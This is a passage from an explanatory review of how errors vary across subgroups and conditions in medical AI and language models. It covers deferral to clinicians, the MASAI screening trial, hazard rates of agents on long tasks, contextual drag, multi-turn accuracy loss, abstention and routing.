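One of its examples is pneumothorax, or air trapped around a lung, where a chest drain can mislead a model just as it does with fluid around the lungs. A model's AUC is the probability that it gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random X-ray without it. The AUC here was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. The drain is an example of the slow loop, since it is in the X-ray only because somebody had already diagnosed the pneumothorax.

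The paper describes three ways to find such groups. Experts can list the likely subtypes in advance and label them, examine the model's errors for a pattern, or let a clustering algorithm group similar images, as in slice discovery. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore nuisance variables, so clustering may miss the differences in image acquisition that cause errors.

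*Beyond Metadata* (2026) explains that failures often concentrate in technical, anatomical or demographic groups, and that the hospital records most readily available to developers don't always identify these groups.

Even when the records identify a group, its measured error rate can be wrong. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness if the data reflect existing disparities. Suppose two groups each contain 100 ill patients, but doctors diagnosed 90 in the first group and 60 in the second. A model that finds exactly the diagnosed patients has a measured sensitivity of 100% in both groups, but its true sensitivity is 90% in the first and 60% in the second.

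### Learning when to defer

If a model and a clinician make mistakes on different patients, a system can do better than either by choosing between them case by case. Fixed rules for combining them are less effective. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* compares an AI system with one emergency physician on chest X-rays and calculates the results of two such rules. Flagging a finding if either reported it would have given a sensitivity of 90.0% and a specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) of 90.0%. Requiring both to report it would have raised specificity to 99.5% but lowered sensitivity to 45.0%.

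Learning to defer uses past cases to decide who should answer each new one. Madras and colleagues introduced the problem, according to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025). In the method of Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, the network treats "defer" as one more possible answer. If $y$ is the right answer in a training case and $m$ is the expert's recorded answer, the loss is

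$$-\log p_y - \mathbf{1}[m = y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[m=y]$ is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. The average loss is lowest when the network's probability for each diagnosis is proportional to the chance that the diagnosis is right, and its probability for "defer" is proportional to the chance that the expert is right. Suppose a scan has a 70% chance of being benign and a 30% chance of being malignant, and the expert is right on 80% of such scans. Dividing by the total of 1.8 gives 39% for benign, 17% for malignant and 44% for "defer", so the system defers.

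This applies the rule for a fallback that also errs, because the network learns where the expert makes mistakes as well as where it makes its own. But it requires retraining the diagnostic model, and hospitals often buy models they aren't allowed to change.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a system that leaves the diagnostic model unchanged. CoDoC needs only the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. It looks for the confidence scores at which the clinician does better than the model, weighting sensitivity by $\lambda$ and specificity by $1-\lambda$.

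Where the score is high enough for the model to report cancer, deferring changes the result only if the clinician would clear the patient. Deferring at score $z$ therefore helps if

$$(1-\lambda)\,P(z,\ \text{cleared} \mid \text{healthy}) > \lambda\,P(z,\ \text{cleared} \mid \text{ill}).$$

Suppose 2% of healthy women and 10% of women with cancer have scores in a certain high range, and clinicians would clear 90% of those healthy women and 30% of those with cancer. Deferring to clinicians in this range raises specificity by 1.8 points and lowers sensitivity by 3 points. With equal weights, the system should keep the model's answer. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the weighted gain is 1.26 and the weighted loss is 0.9, so the system should defer. The same comparison applies to low scores, except that deferring there raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

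The data for estimating these probabilities are scarce. The main UK dataset for fitting CoDoC contained 12,169 cases but only 243 cancers, so Dvijotham and colleagues smoothed the score distributions. Without smoothing, many thresholds fit the past cases equally well, and some work badly on new ones.

They tested the system on mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months, and on two American datasets. Some rows of the table show two settings of CoDoC, one favouring sensitivity and one favouring specificity. Each pair of figures gives sensitivity, then specificity, in per cent.

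| Data and fallback | CoDoC | Clinicians alone | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, first reader | 72.6 / 91.8 or 64.4 / 96.5 | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 |
| UK, two readers with arbitration | 71.0 / 95.1 or 68.3 / 96.9 | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 |
| US dataset 1, one reader | 56.9 / 87.5 or 50.0 / 91.2 | 50.0 / 88.0 | 48.3 / 86.3 |
| US dataset 2, one reader | 96.7 / 90.9 | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 |

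In the UK, radiologists would have had 66% less reading to do than with two readers for every woman. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, but the false-positive rate in the table falls from 3.9% to 3.1%, a drop of about a fifth. The last row is based on only about 30 cancers, so a sensitivity of 96.7% means the system found 29 of them.

Deferral doesn't always help. On chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of five commercial models. For the other two, the researchers found that no rule based on the confidence score could have brought a significant improvement. Such a rule helps only if the clinician is better than the model at some scores. That may not be the case even when the two err on different patients, because those patients can be scattered across all scores.

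The same limit applies to hidden subtypes, because CoDoC's error profile depends only on the model's score. If a score of 0.1 is nearly always right overall but often wrong for patients without a chest drain, CoDoC will accept it for everyone. Knowing the stage of a disease can help. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scarring, radiologists were better than the model at diagnosing cirrhosis but worse at diagnosing early scarring. A system that chose between them reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74–92%.

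All of CoDoC's results come from recorded decisions. Google DeepMind (2023) calls the settings "hypothetical" because no clinician received a case that the system had deferred. A radiologist who sees only deferred cases might read them more carefully, or more slowly, than they would in ordinary work. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) adds the option of showing clinicians the model's output, which makes their behaviour even harder to predict from old records, since they may trust the output too much or too little.

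### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested how radiologists work with a model. From April 2021 to December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those scored 1–9 and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

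The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table adds detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, group sizes from The ASCO Post and figures for extremely dense breasts from Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

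| Outcome | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Sensitivity in extremely dense breasts | 71.1% | 60% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did so narrowly. It therefore shows that AI-supported screening was not much worse by this measure, but not whether it was better. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, to about 1.1 readings per mammogram.

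The higher sensitivity is statistically significant, but about two-thirds of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers afterwards. The rates imply about 340 screen-detected and 82 interval cancers with AI, and about 264 and 93 without. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 340/433, or 78.5%. Some of the extra cancers found at screening may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of them were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would provide better evidence.

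A retrospective error profile can't answer the trial's main question. In the Norwegian data of *Performance across different versions*, the software version used in MASAI gave 87% of screen-detected cancers a score of 10. Under the MASAI rule, only one radiologist would have read the other 13%. The records can't show whether that radiologist, having seen a low score, would have missed them, or what a biopsy would have found in women whom the model flags but the original readers cleared. In a randomised trial, radiologists respond to the real scores and doctors follow up the women under the new procedure. Because the women are assigned to groups at random, a difference in outcomes larger than chance can explain must come from the procedure.

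The researchers also checked for harm before the trial was complete. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical work, reports the interim results for the first 80,033 women. Screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without AI, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false positive.

But the trial gives only the average effect of one procedure in one country's screening programme, so it doesn't replace an error profile. It can't separate the effect of assigning one or two readers from the effect of marking suspicious areas, because the AI group had both. It also tested only one version of the software. In the Norwegian data, the share of screen-detected cancers scored 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5% with a newer version, while the share of interval cancers scored 10 stayed at about 45%. A hospital that updates the software changes which cancers get a second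 reader, and has to judge from retrospective data whether the trial's result still applies.

### Are small groups too noisy to act on?

Developers sometimes object, with some justification, that results for small groups are too uncertain to guide decisions. In CoDoC's second American dataset, the diagnostic model found 26 of about 30 cancers, or 87%, with a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 96%. Splitting those cancers by age or breast density would leave very few in each group. A hospital that stopped using a model for every group with poor results in a small sample would often withdraw it from patients it was helping.

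Pooled estimation is a partial reply. As in the regression method of Herlihy and colleagues, each group borrows information from the others. In the simplest version,

$$\text{pooled estimate} = \text{overall} + w\,(\text{group} - \text{overall}), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2},$$

where $\tau$ is how much the true rates usually differ between groups and $\sigma$ is the standard error of the group's own result. Suppose that a model's sensitivity is 80% overall and typically varies by 5 points between hospitals. At one hospital it found 12 of 20 cancers, or 60%, with a standard error of about 9 points. Then $w$ is 0.24 and the pooled estimate is 75%, give or take 9 points. If it had found 120 of 200 cancers, also 60%, the pooled estimate would be 65%.

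The first estimate implies about a 12% chance that the true sensitivity is below 70%. That is weak grounds for withdrawing the model, but it may be enough to justify having a second reader check every scan until the hospital has more results.

If the hospital's scanner has a fault, the true sensitivity may be 60%, and the pooled estimate will stay too high until many more cancers have appeared. A team should publish the unpooled result and the number of cases next to the pooled one.

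### Legal duties to report performance by group

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats a medical AI system as high-risk if the device rules require an outside body to assess it. Its makers must use data that represent the people and places it is intended for. The technical documentation must give the system's accuracy overall and for specific groups of people, and the instructions for users must describe performance by group "when appropriate". The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy for any group.

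As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The original text sets a start date of 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to August 2028 at the latest.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this mainly through non-binding guidance. Its guidance on AI-enabled device software, issued as a draft in January 2025, advises makers to test performance in relevant groups, defined for example by sex, age, race, clinical site and equipment, and to report the results with their uncertainty. For some kinds of radiology software, binding rules require the labelling to summarise test results by factors such as lesion characteristics, disease stage and imaging equipment. Neither the European nor the American provisions can make a developer report results for a subtype that no one has labelled.

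## Language models: error by task, length and context

People can ask a language model almost anything, so its errors are even harder to sort into known groups than a medical model's. No sensor measures its state either, so researchers describe the task by its subject, difficulty, wording and length, and by the text already in the model's context. That context includes the model's own earlier output, so one error can lead to others.

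### Failures on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants. Part of this drop would occur even if errors were independent, since four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time are all right only 89% of the time.

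Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses.

Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models got wrong in four tries. Selecting questions this way is good for finding weaknesses but, like any search for the worst cell, overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general.

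The error rate of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, also varies by task. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gave each agent three tries at every task. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 91.3% of the general tasks at least once and 75.2% all three times. If every task had the same chance of success, that chance would have to be 56% to give the first figure, and the agent would solve only 17% of tasks all three times. Most of the risk of failure must therefore lie in particular tasks.

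The "sometimes" group had grown from 10% with Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because the newer model occasionally solved tasks that the older one never did. A user who sees the model succeed once on such a task has little evidence that it will succeed on the next trial.

### Predicting success on a single task

An error profile for a language model would give the chance of failure on a task before the model attempts it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a way to estimate this:

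1. Rate each task in a set of benchmarks by how much it demands of each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, such as logical reasoning or natural science.
2. Test a language model on these tasks and work out its ability level on each scale.
3. Train an assessor, which is a separate model that predicts from the ratings whether the language model will succeed on a new task.

*Scales++* (2025), which reuses the scales, reports that another language model (GPT-4o) gives the ratings, from 0 to 5, by following a written rubric. Six levels on 18 scales make about 100 trillion possible combinations, too many for any test to cover, so the assessor has to pool results from similar tasks, as regression does for small groups of patients.

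*General Scales* reports high predictive power on new tasks, including tasks and whole benchmarks of kinds the assessor had not seen. But an assessor can rank unfamiliar tasks correctly and still misjudge the risk. Suppose it predicts 95% success on one group of tasks and 60% on another, and the true rates on a new benchmark are 85% and 40%. The order is right, but a user who accepts only the first group will see three times as many failures as expected. The ratings may also miss what makes a task hard for a model. For example, the question about coffee mugs would probably get a low rating on every scale.

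*PredictaBoard* (2025) is a benchmark for predicting when a language model will err. It scores a model and an assessor as a pair, on familiar and unfamiliar data, with predictability as a goal alongside accuracy. A less accurate model can be more useful if its failures are predictable. Suppose a job tolerates errors on only 2% of tasks. A model that is right 90% of the time is unusable for that job if its failures follow no pattern. But a model that is right 80% of the time can do 70% of the tasks if an assessor can pick out a set of that size on which the model errs only 1% of the time.

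### Does the risk stay constant during a long task?

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. An agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, provided it hasn't failed already. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks succeeds at a quarter of two-hour tasks. The 80% horizon should be

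$$\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} = 0.32$$

times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The 99% horizon would be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

Tasks differ in their risk of failure, which this account ignores. If every task has a 1% chance of failure at each of 100 steps, 37% of tasks succeed. If half the tasks have no risk and the other half have a 2% risk per step, the average risk per step is still 1% at the start, but 57% of tasks succeed and all the failures are in the risky half.

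| Steps completed | Success if every task has a 1% risk | Success if half have none and half have 2% | Average risk at the next step in the mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| 50 | 61% | 68% | 0.53% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 0.23% |
| 200 | 13% | 51% | 0.03% |

The hazard is constant within every task, but in the mixed set it appears to fall as runs go on. This is because the risky runs fail early, so most of the remaining runs are safe ones.

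Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter for whether the hazard rises or falls. The parameter was below 1 for every model, meaning that the hazard falls. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis. But he had already mentioned in a footnote to his 2025 paper that mixing tasks with different hazards would produce the same pattern.

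Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's standard curve, when it is shallow enough, fits constant, falling and rising hazards within tasks equally well. The curve is shallow enough whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is about what METR found. No amount of further data of the same kind would show which of the three hazards is present.

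Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard changes within a task. In the table, if every task has a 1% risk per step, the chance that two runs of a 100-step task both succeed is 0.37², or 13%, which is also the success rate at 200 steps. In the mixed set, both figures are 51%. They match for any mixture of constant hazards, because doing 100 steps of a task twice carries the same risk as doing 200 steps once. A single long run is riskier than two short ones if the hazard rises within a task, and safer if it falls.

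Zhao estimated how many times longer a task must be for the success rate to fall to the square of its original value. A constant hazard gives a factor of 2, and a falling hazard gives at least 2. For the five most capable models in the first of METR's two data releases, the median was about 1.3, and all five confidence intervals lay below 2 even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. This suggests a rising hazard. The evidence from the second release is less clear. Three of the five models that allowed the same comparison had intervals below 2, but none of ten models did when the analysis used only tasks that people had been timed completing. None of the main analyses gave an interval entirely above 2, so neither release provides good evidence of a falling hazard.

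The test assumes that runs of the same task are independent, and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. It also treats a two-hour task as a one-hour task continued for another hour. If longer tasks are instead a harder kind of task, a constant hazard within each task could look like a rising one. Only tests of the same task at several lengths can distinguish these explanations.

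Ord's original rule is still a fair summary near the 50% horizon, but it isn't evidence about how agents fail and shouldn't be extrapolated to high reliability. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, yet Ord reports that the two curves' estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20. A single half-life also doesn't show the most useful fact in the mixed example, that a user who could recognise the risky half of the tasks could give them to someone else and have no failures on the rest.

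### Are errors on long tasks less consistent?

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) studies how errors vary between attempts by splitting error into squared bias plus variance. If a model picks the same wrong option every time it answers a multiple-choice question, its error is all bias, while changes in its answer between attempts add variance. The paper calls variance's share of the total "error-incoherence" and reports that errors become less consistent on longer tasks, even after controlling for difficulty.

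A constant hazard, meaning the same chance of a first error at each step, would produce this result without any change in the model. The first error can occur at any of ten steps in a ten-step run and any of 100 steps in a 100-step run, so failed long runs end in more varied ways.

The result also depends on what counts as the same error. If a test records only success or failure and a task's success rate is $p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. These add up to $1-p$, so the variance's share of the total error is $p$. For the risky tasks in the example, $p$ falls from 82% after 10 steps to 13% after 100, so by this measure errors become more consistent on longer tasks.

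*The Hot Mess of AI* compares high-variance failures to industrial accidents, and biased failures to the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. But a biased error need not come from an objective, since a model can miscount the same mugs every time without having one. The distinction between variance and bias is more useful for choosing a remedy, because a majority vote over several attempts reduces variable errors but not consistent ones, just as averaging camera estimates reduces their spread but not their bias.

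### Errors that feed on the context

The hazard calculations treat steps as independent, but a model's own mistakes stay in its context. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the effect of these mistakes with a task that needs no planning. The model gets a list of words with a number for each. In each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best of the seven models tested, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

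To find out why, they edited the transcripts, replacing the model's earlier answers with right or wrong ones. The larger the share of wrong answers in the transcript, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models were nearly perfect after an error-free transcript, so length was not their main problem, but wrong answers still made them less accurate.

This is a feedback loop like the drifting car's. Suppose, as a simple illustration, that the chance of an error in each turn is 1% plus half the share of wrong answers so far. The share then settles at 2%, because 1% plus half of 2% is 2%. With a factor of 0.9 instead of one half, it settles at 10%. With a factor of 1 or more, errors accumulate until almost every answer is wrong. The factor plays the same role as the product of slope and gain in Dean and colleagues' theorem, which also had to stay below 1. Early mistakes increase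 the risk most. With a factor of one half, a mistake in the first turn raises the risk in the second to 51%, while a mistake in turn 100 raises the next turn's risk by only about half a percentage point.

When the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, earlier errors no longer made later ones more likely. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning may train models to produce the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in the text, and because the models' earlier reasoning isn't in their context when a new turn starts. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. If the error rate per step is constant, it is about 0.01% for GPT-5 and 0.05% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

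Newer work suggests that reasoning is only a partial remedy. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave reasoning models a maths problem and a wrong solution, and told them to check the solution before writing their own. The table shows average results for 60 fairly hard problems from four competitions.

| Model | Solved with no draft | Solved with one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
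| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |

The strongest models lost only two or three points, a small drop on a set of 60 problems. The open-weight models lost far more, including Qwen3-32B, a member of the family whose reasoning versions had ignored wrong answers in the adding task. The results probably differ because the old answers in the adding task are for earlier turns, and the model can calculate the new step without using them as a guide, while a wrong draft is an attempt at the same problem the model has to solve.

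Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't remove the effect. In an arithmetic puzzle, their new solutions were still closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written from scratch were. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own work, its accuracy fell with each round, while a majority vote over fresh attempts became steadily more accurate. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found a similar pattern in seven open-weight models on multiple-choice science questions. When the context contained wrong answers, more than 75% of the models' own wrong answers repeated one of those. The models also became more confident.

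These experiments mostly insert mistakes that the model might never have made. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) shows that when the model was likely to choose the failed move anyway, it was less likely to repeat the move if it stayed in the context than if it was deleted, although many repeats remained. Inserted mistakes are therefore a poor guide to how a model responds to its own, just as pushing a car off course was a poor substitute for the states it reached by itself.

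Text in a model's context can also cause errors even when the text itself is correct. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested a model that had to process records, recognise duplicates and keep a running count. In the basic version, the model made no counting errors but missed more duplicates as the task went on. Adding irrelevant text before each step made the count fail in every run. An error profile measured on short, clean contexts would show neither problem.

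### Losing track over several turns

Error can also rise when a user explains the task bit by bit, as happens in ordinary use. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) took complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code or captions, and split them into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The 15 models scored 90% on average with the full instructions and 65% with the pieces, even though the multi-turn score counted the best of several attempts. The paper also gives an average drop of 39%. This is larger than the relative drop from 90% to 65%, which is about 28%, presumably because the paper averages the relative losses and these are greatest where scores were low to begin with.

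"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" ran each conversation ten times to test whether models became less able or less reliable when instructions were spread over several turns instead of given all at once. Models' scores in their best tenth of runs fell by 15%, while the gap between their best and worst tenths grew by 112%. The models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early and then rely on it even after the user supplied information that contradicted it.

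That is the same mechanism as a wrong draft, except that the model writes the draft itself. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead propose that models misread what the user wants but lose none of their ability. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that misreads an incomplete request will write a bad first draft.

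Newer models still do worse in multi-turn conversations. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and found that the average drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10–20%. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) also found that frontier models did worse in conversations where the user clarifies, rejects or revises a request than on single-turn versions of the same tasks.

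Two other tests are harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the later ones, but the later questions may be harder. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 74.7% on the opening request to 68.6% on the second follow-up. The grading model had no access to evidence from earlier requests, so it may have marked some good follow-up answers as wrong.

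Training can close much of the gap between single-turn and multi-turn accuracy. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to wait until it had the whole request and then answer as it would in a single turn. Its multi-turn accuracy rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. A simpler remedy is for users to ask the model for a summary of the requirements and start a new conversation with it. This returns the model to a state in which it is accurate, as a well-chosen route does for a robot.

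### Confidence and abstention

Chow's rule, which says to abstain when the chance of an error exceeds the relative cost of abstaining, applies to language models too, but ordinary benchmarks reward guessing. They give 1 for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and an abstention, so a guess can only help. If a wrong answer instead loses $\lambda$ points, a model with a chance $p$ of being right should answer only when

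$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses $\lambda = 3$ points, and an abstention scores zero. A model then gains on average by answering only when its chance of being right is above 75%. Consider two models given the same 100 questions. The first answers all of them and gets 70 right, while the second answers 60 and gets 57 right. The first leads 70 to 57 if only right answers count, but with the penalty it scores −20 and the second scores 48. The penalty should reflect how much harm a mistake does in the intended use, so no single value suits every benchmark.

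A better score doesn't help unless the model can detect questions it can't answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with no known answer, missing details or false premises. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at it on average, even in maths and science, where that training is supposed to help. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have internal signs of whether a problem is solvable but often don't abstain when it isn't. A monitor that reads a model's internal activations might therefore work better than asking the model whether it can answer, as the run-time check on the taxiing aircraft did for pictures.

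Models are also poor at recognizing their own errors. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave frontier models problems with invented laws of physics, then asked whether they had made an error. When they had, they answered no at least two-thirds of the time. The rate was 83% for the easiest set of laws and 67% for the hardest, but each set had only 6 to 15 trials with an error, too few for the difference to mean much.

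A model's reported confidence can match its accuracy on average but not in particular subjects. Suppose that when a model reports 90% confidence, it is right on 95% of programming questions but only 60% of legal ones. Its confidence would pass the 75% threshold in both subjects, and with $\lambda = 3$ it would lose an average of 0.6 points per legal question. A developer can correct this by measuring accuracy for each combination of subject and reported confidence. The results on wrong answers in the context suggest also measuring accuracy separately when the context contains a mistake, because a model that has just seen one may be both less accurate and more confident.

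### Routing between models

A language model's fallback is often another language model. A router sends easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a larger model. It can decide before the small model starts, using an assessor, or afterwards, using the small model's confidence. Under the rule for a fallback that also errs, the router hands a question over when the small model's chance of error exceeds the larger model's by more than the extra cost.

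Average accuracy is again a poor guide to the benefit of routing questions to a larger model. Suppose the small model would get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the router sends 200 questions to the larger model, including 80 of those 100. If the larger model errs on 10% of the questions it receives, 40 errors remain in total. But if it also gets half of the 80 wrong, at least 60 remain. Such overlap is plausible for visual questions, because models from different companies tend to fail on them, so the router's developer should measure the larger model's errors on the questions the small one gets wrong.

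The router also has to decide how much of the first model's work to pass on. In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, the wrong drafts came from a few open-weight models, so most of the tested models were reading another model's failed attempt. The losses in the table therefore suggest that handing over a half-finished task with its full transcript can make the second model perform worse. Passing on only the original request and any verified results avoids most of this risk, but means repeating some work.

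### Which guarantees carry over from robotics

The methods for vehicles rest on several premises, and language models meet only some of them.

| Premise | Car with a camera | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| New cases come from the same mix as the calibration cases | Same roads, weather and controller | Same kinds of task, users, instructions and model version |
| The system can tell which group a case belongs to | A map shows straights and corners | Possible for fixed kinds of task, difficult in open conversation |
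| Engineers know the dynamics | Equations of motion | Known for adding text to the context, unknown for users' replies |
| Error changes smoothly over a measured state | Plausible for position and heading | No agreed distance between tasks |
| Error depends only on the present state | Plausible if the state includes light and weather | True only if the state includes the whole context |

The first two premises are enough for conformal guarantees. Suppose a company uses a model to answer one kind of customer question and has collected 99 independent cases in which the model was wrong. It sets a threshold at the fifth-highest confidence among them and sends every answer at or below it to a person for review. By the rank argument, the next wrong answer has at most a 5% chance of reaching the customer without review. The company can set a separate threshold for each kind of question. It has to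 take no more than one case from each conversation and collect new cases when the provider updates the model.

The 3/n rule can also bound the rate of harmful runs. If an agent completes 1,000 independent tasks without a harmful action, the bound is 0.3%. It holds only for the same mix of tasks and the same agent design, including its instructions and tools.

Reachable sets don't carry over to language models, because calculating them requires a model of what happens next. An engineer can list everything a car might do in the next second, but not everything a user might write. The exception is when software limits the agent's actions. For example, an agent whose account can read files but not change them can't delete one, whatever text it produces. This guarantee holds in the worst case and doesn't depend on the model's error.

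There is also no good substitute for smoothness, the assumption that similar tasks have similar error rates. *Humanity's First Exam* contains families of questions that a person would call nearly the same, yet models often got one question in a family right and another wrong. Rating tasks on 18 scales gives a way to measure how similar they are, but nothing limits how much the failure rate can differ between two tasks with the same ratings.

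The history of a long task is almost never the same twice, so an engineer can't look up an error rate for each history and has to summarise it instead. The most informative summary would be the share of steps the agent has got wrong so far, but the agent usually doesn't know which steps those are. It can observe cruder signs, such as the number of turns, failed tests or error messages from its tools, and a developer can measure how the failure rate varies with them.
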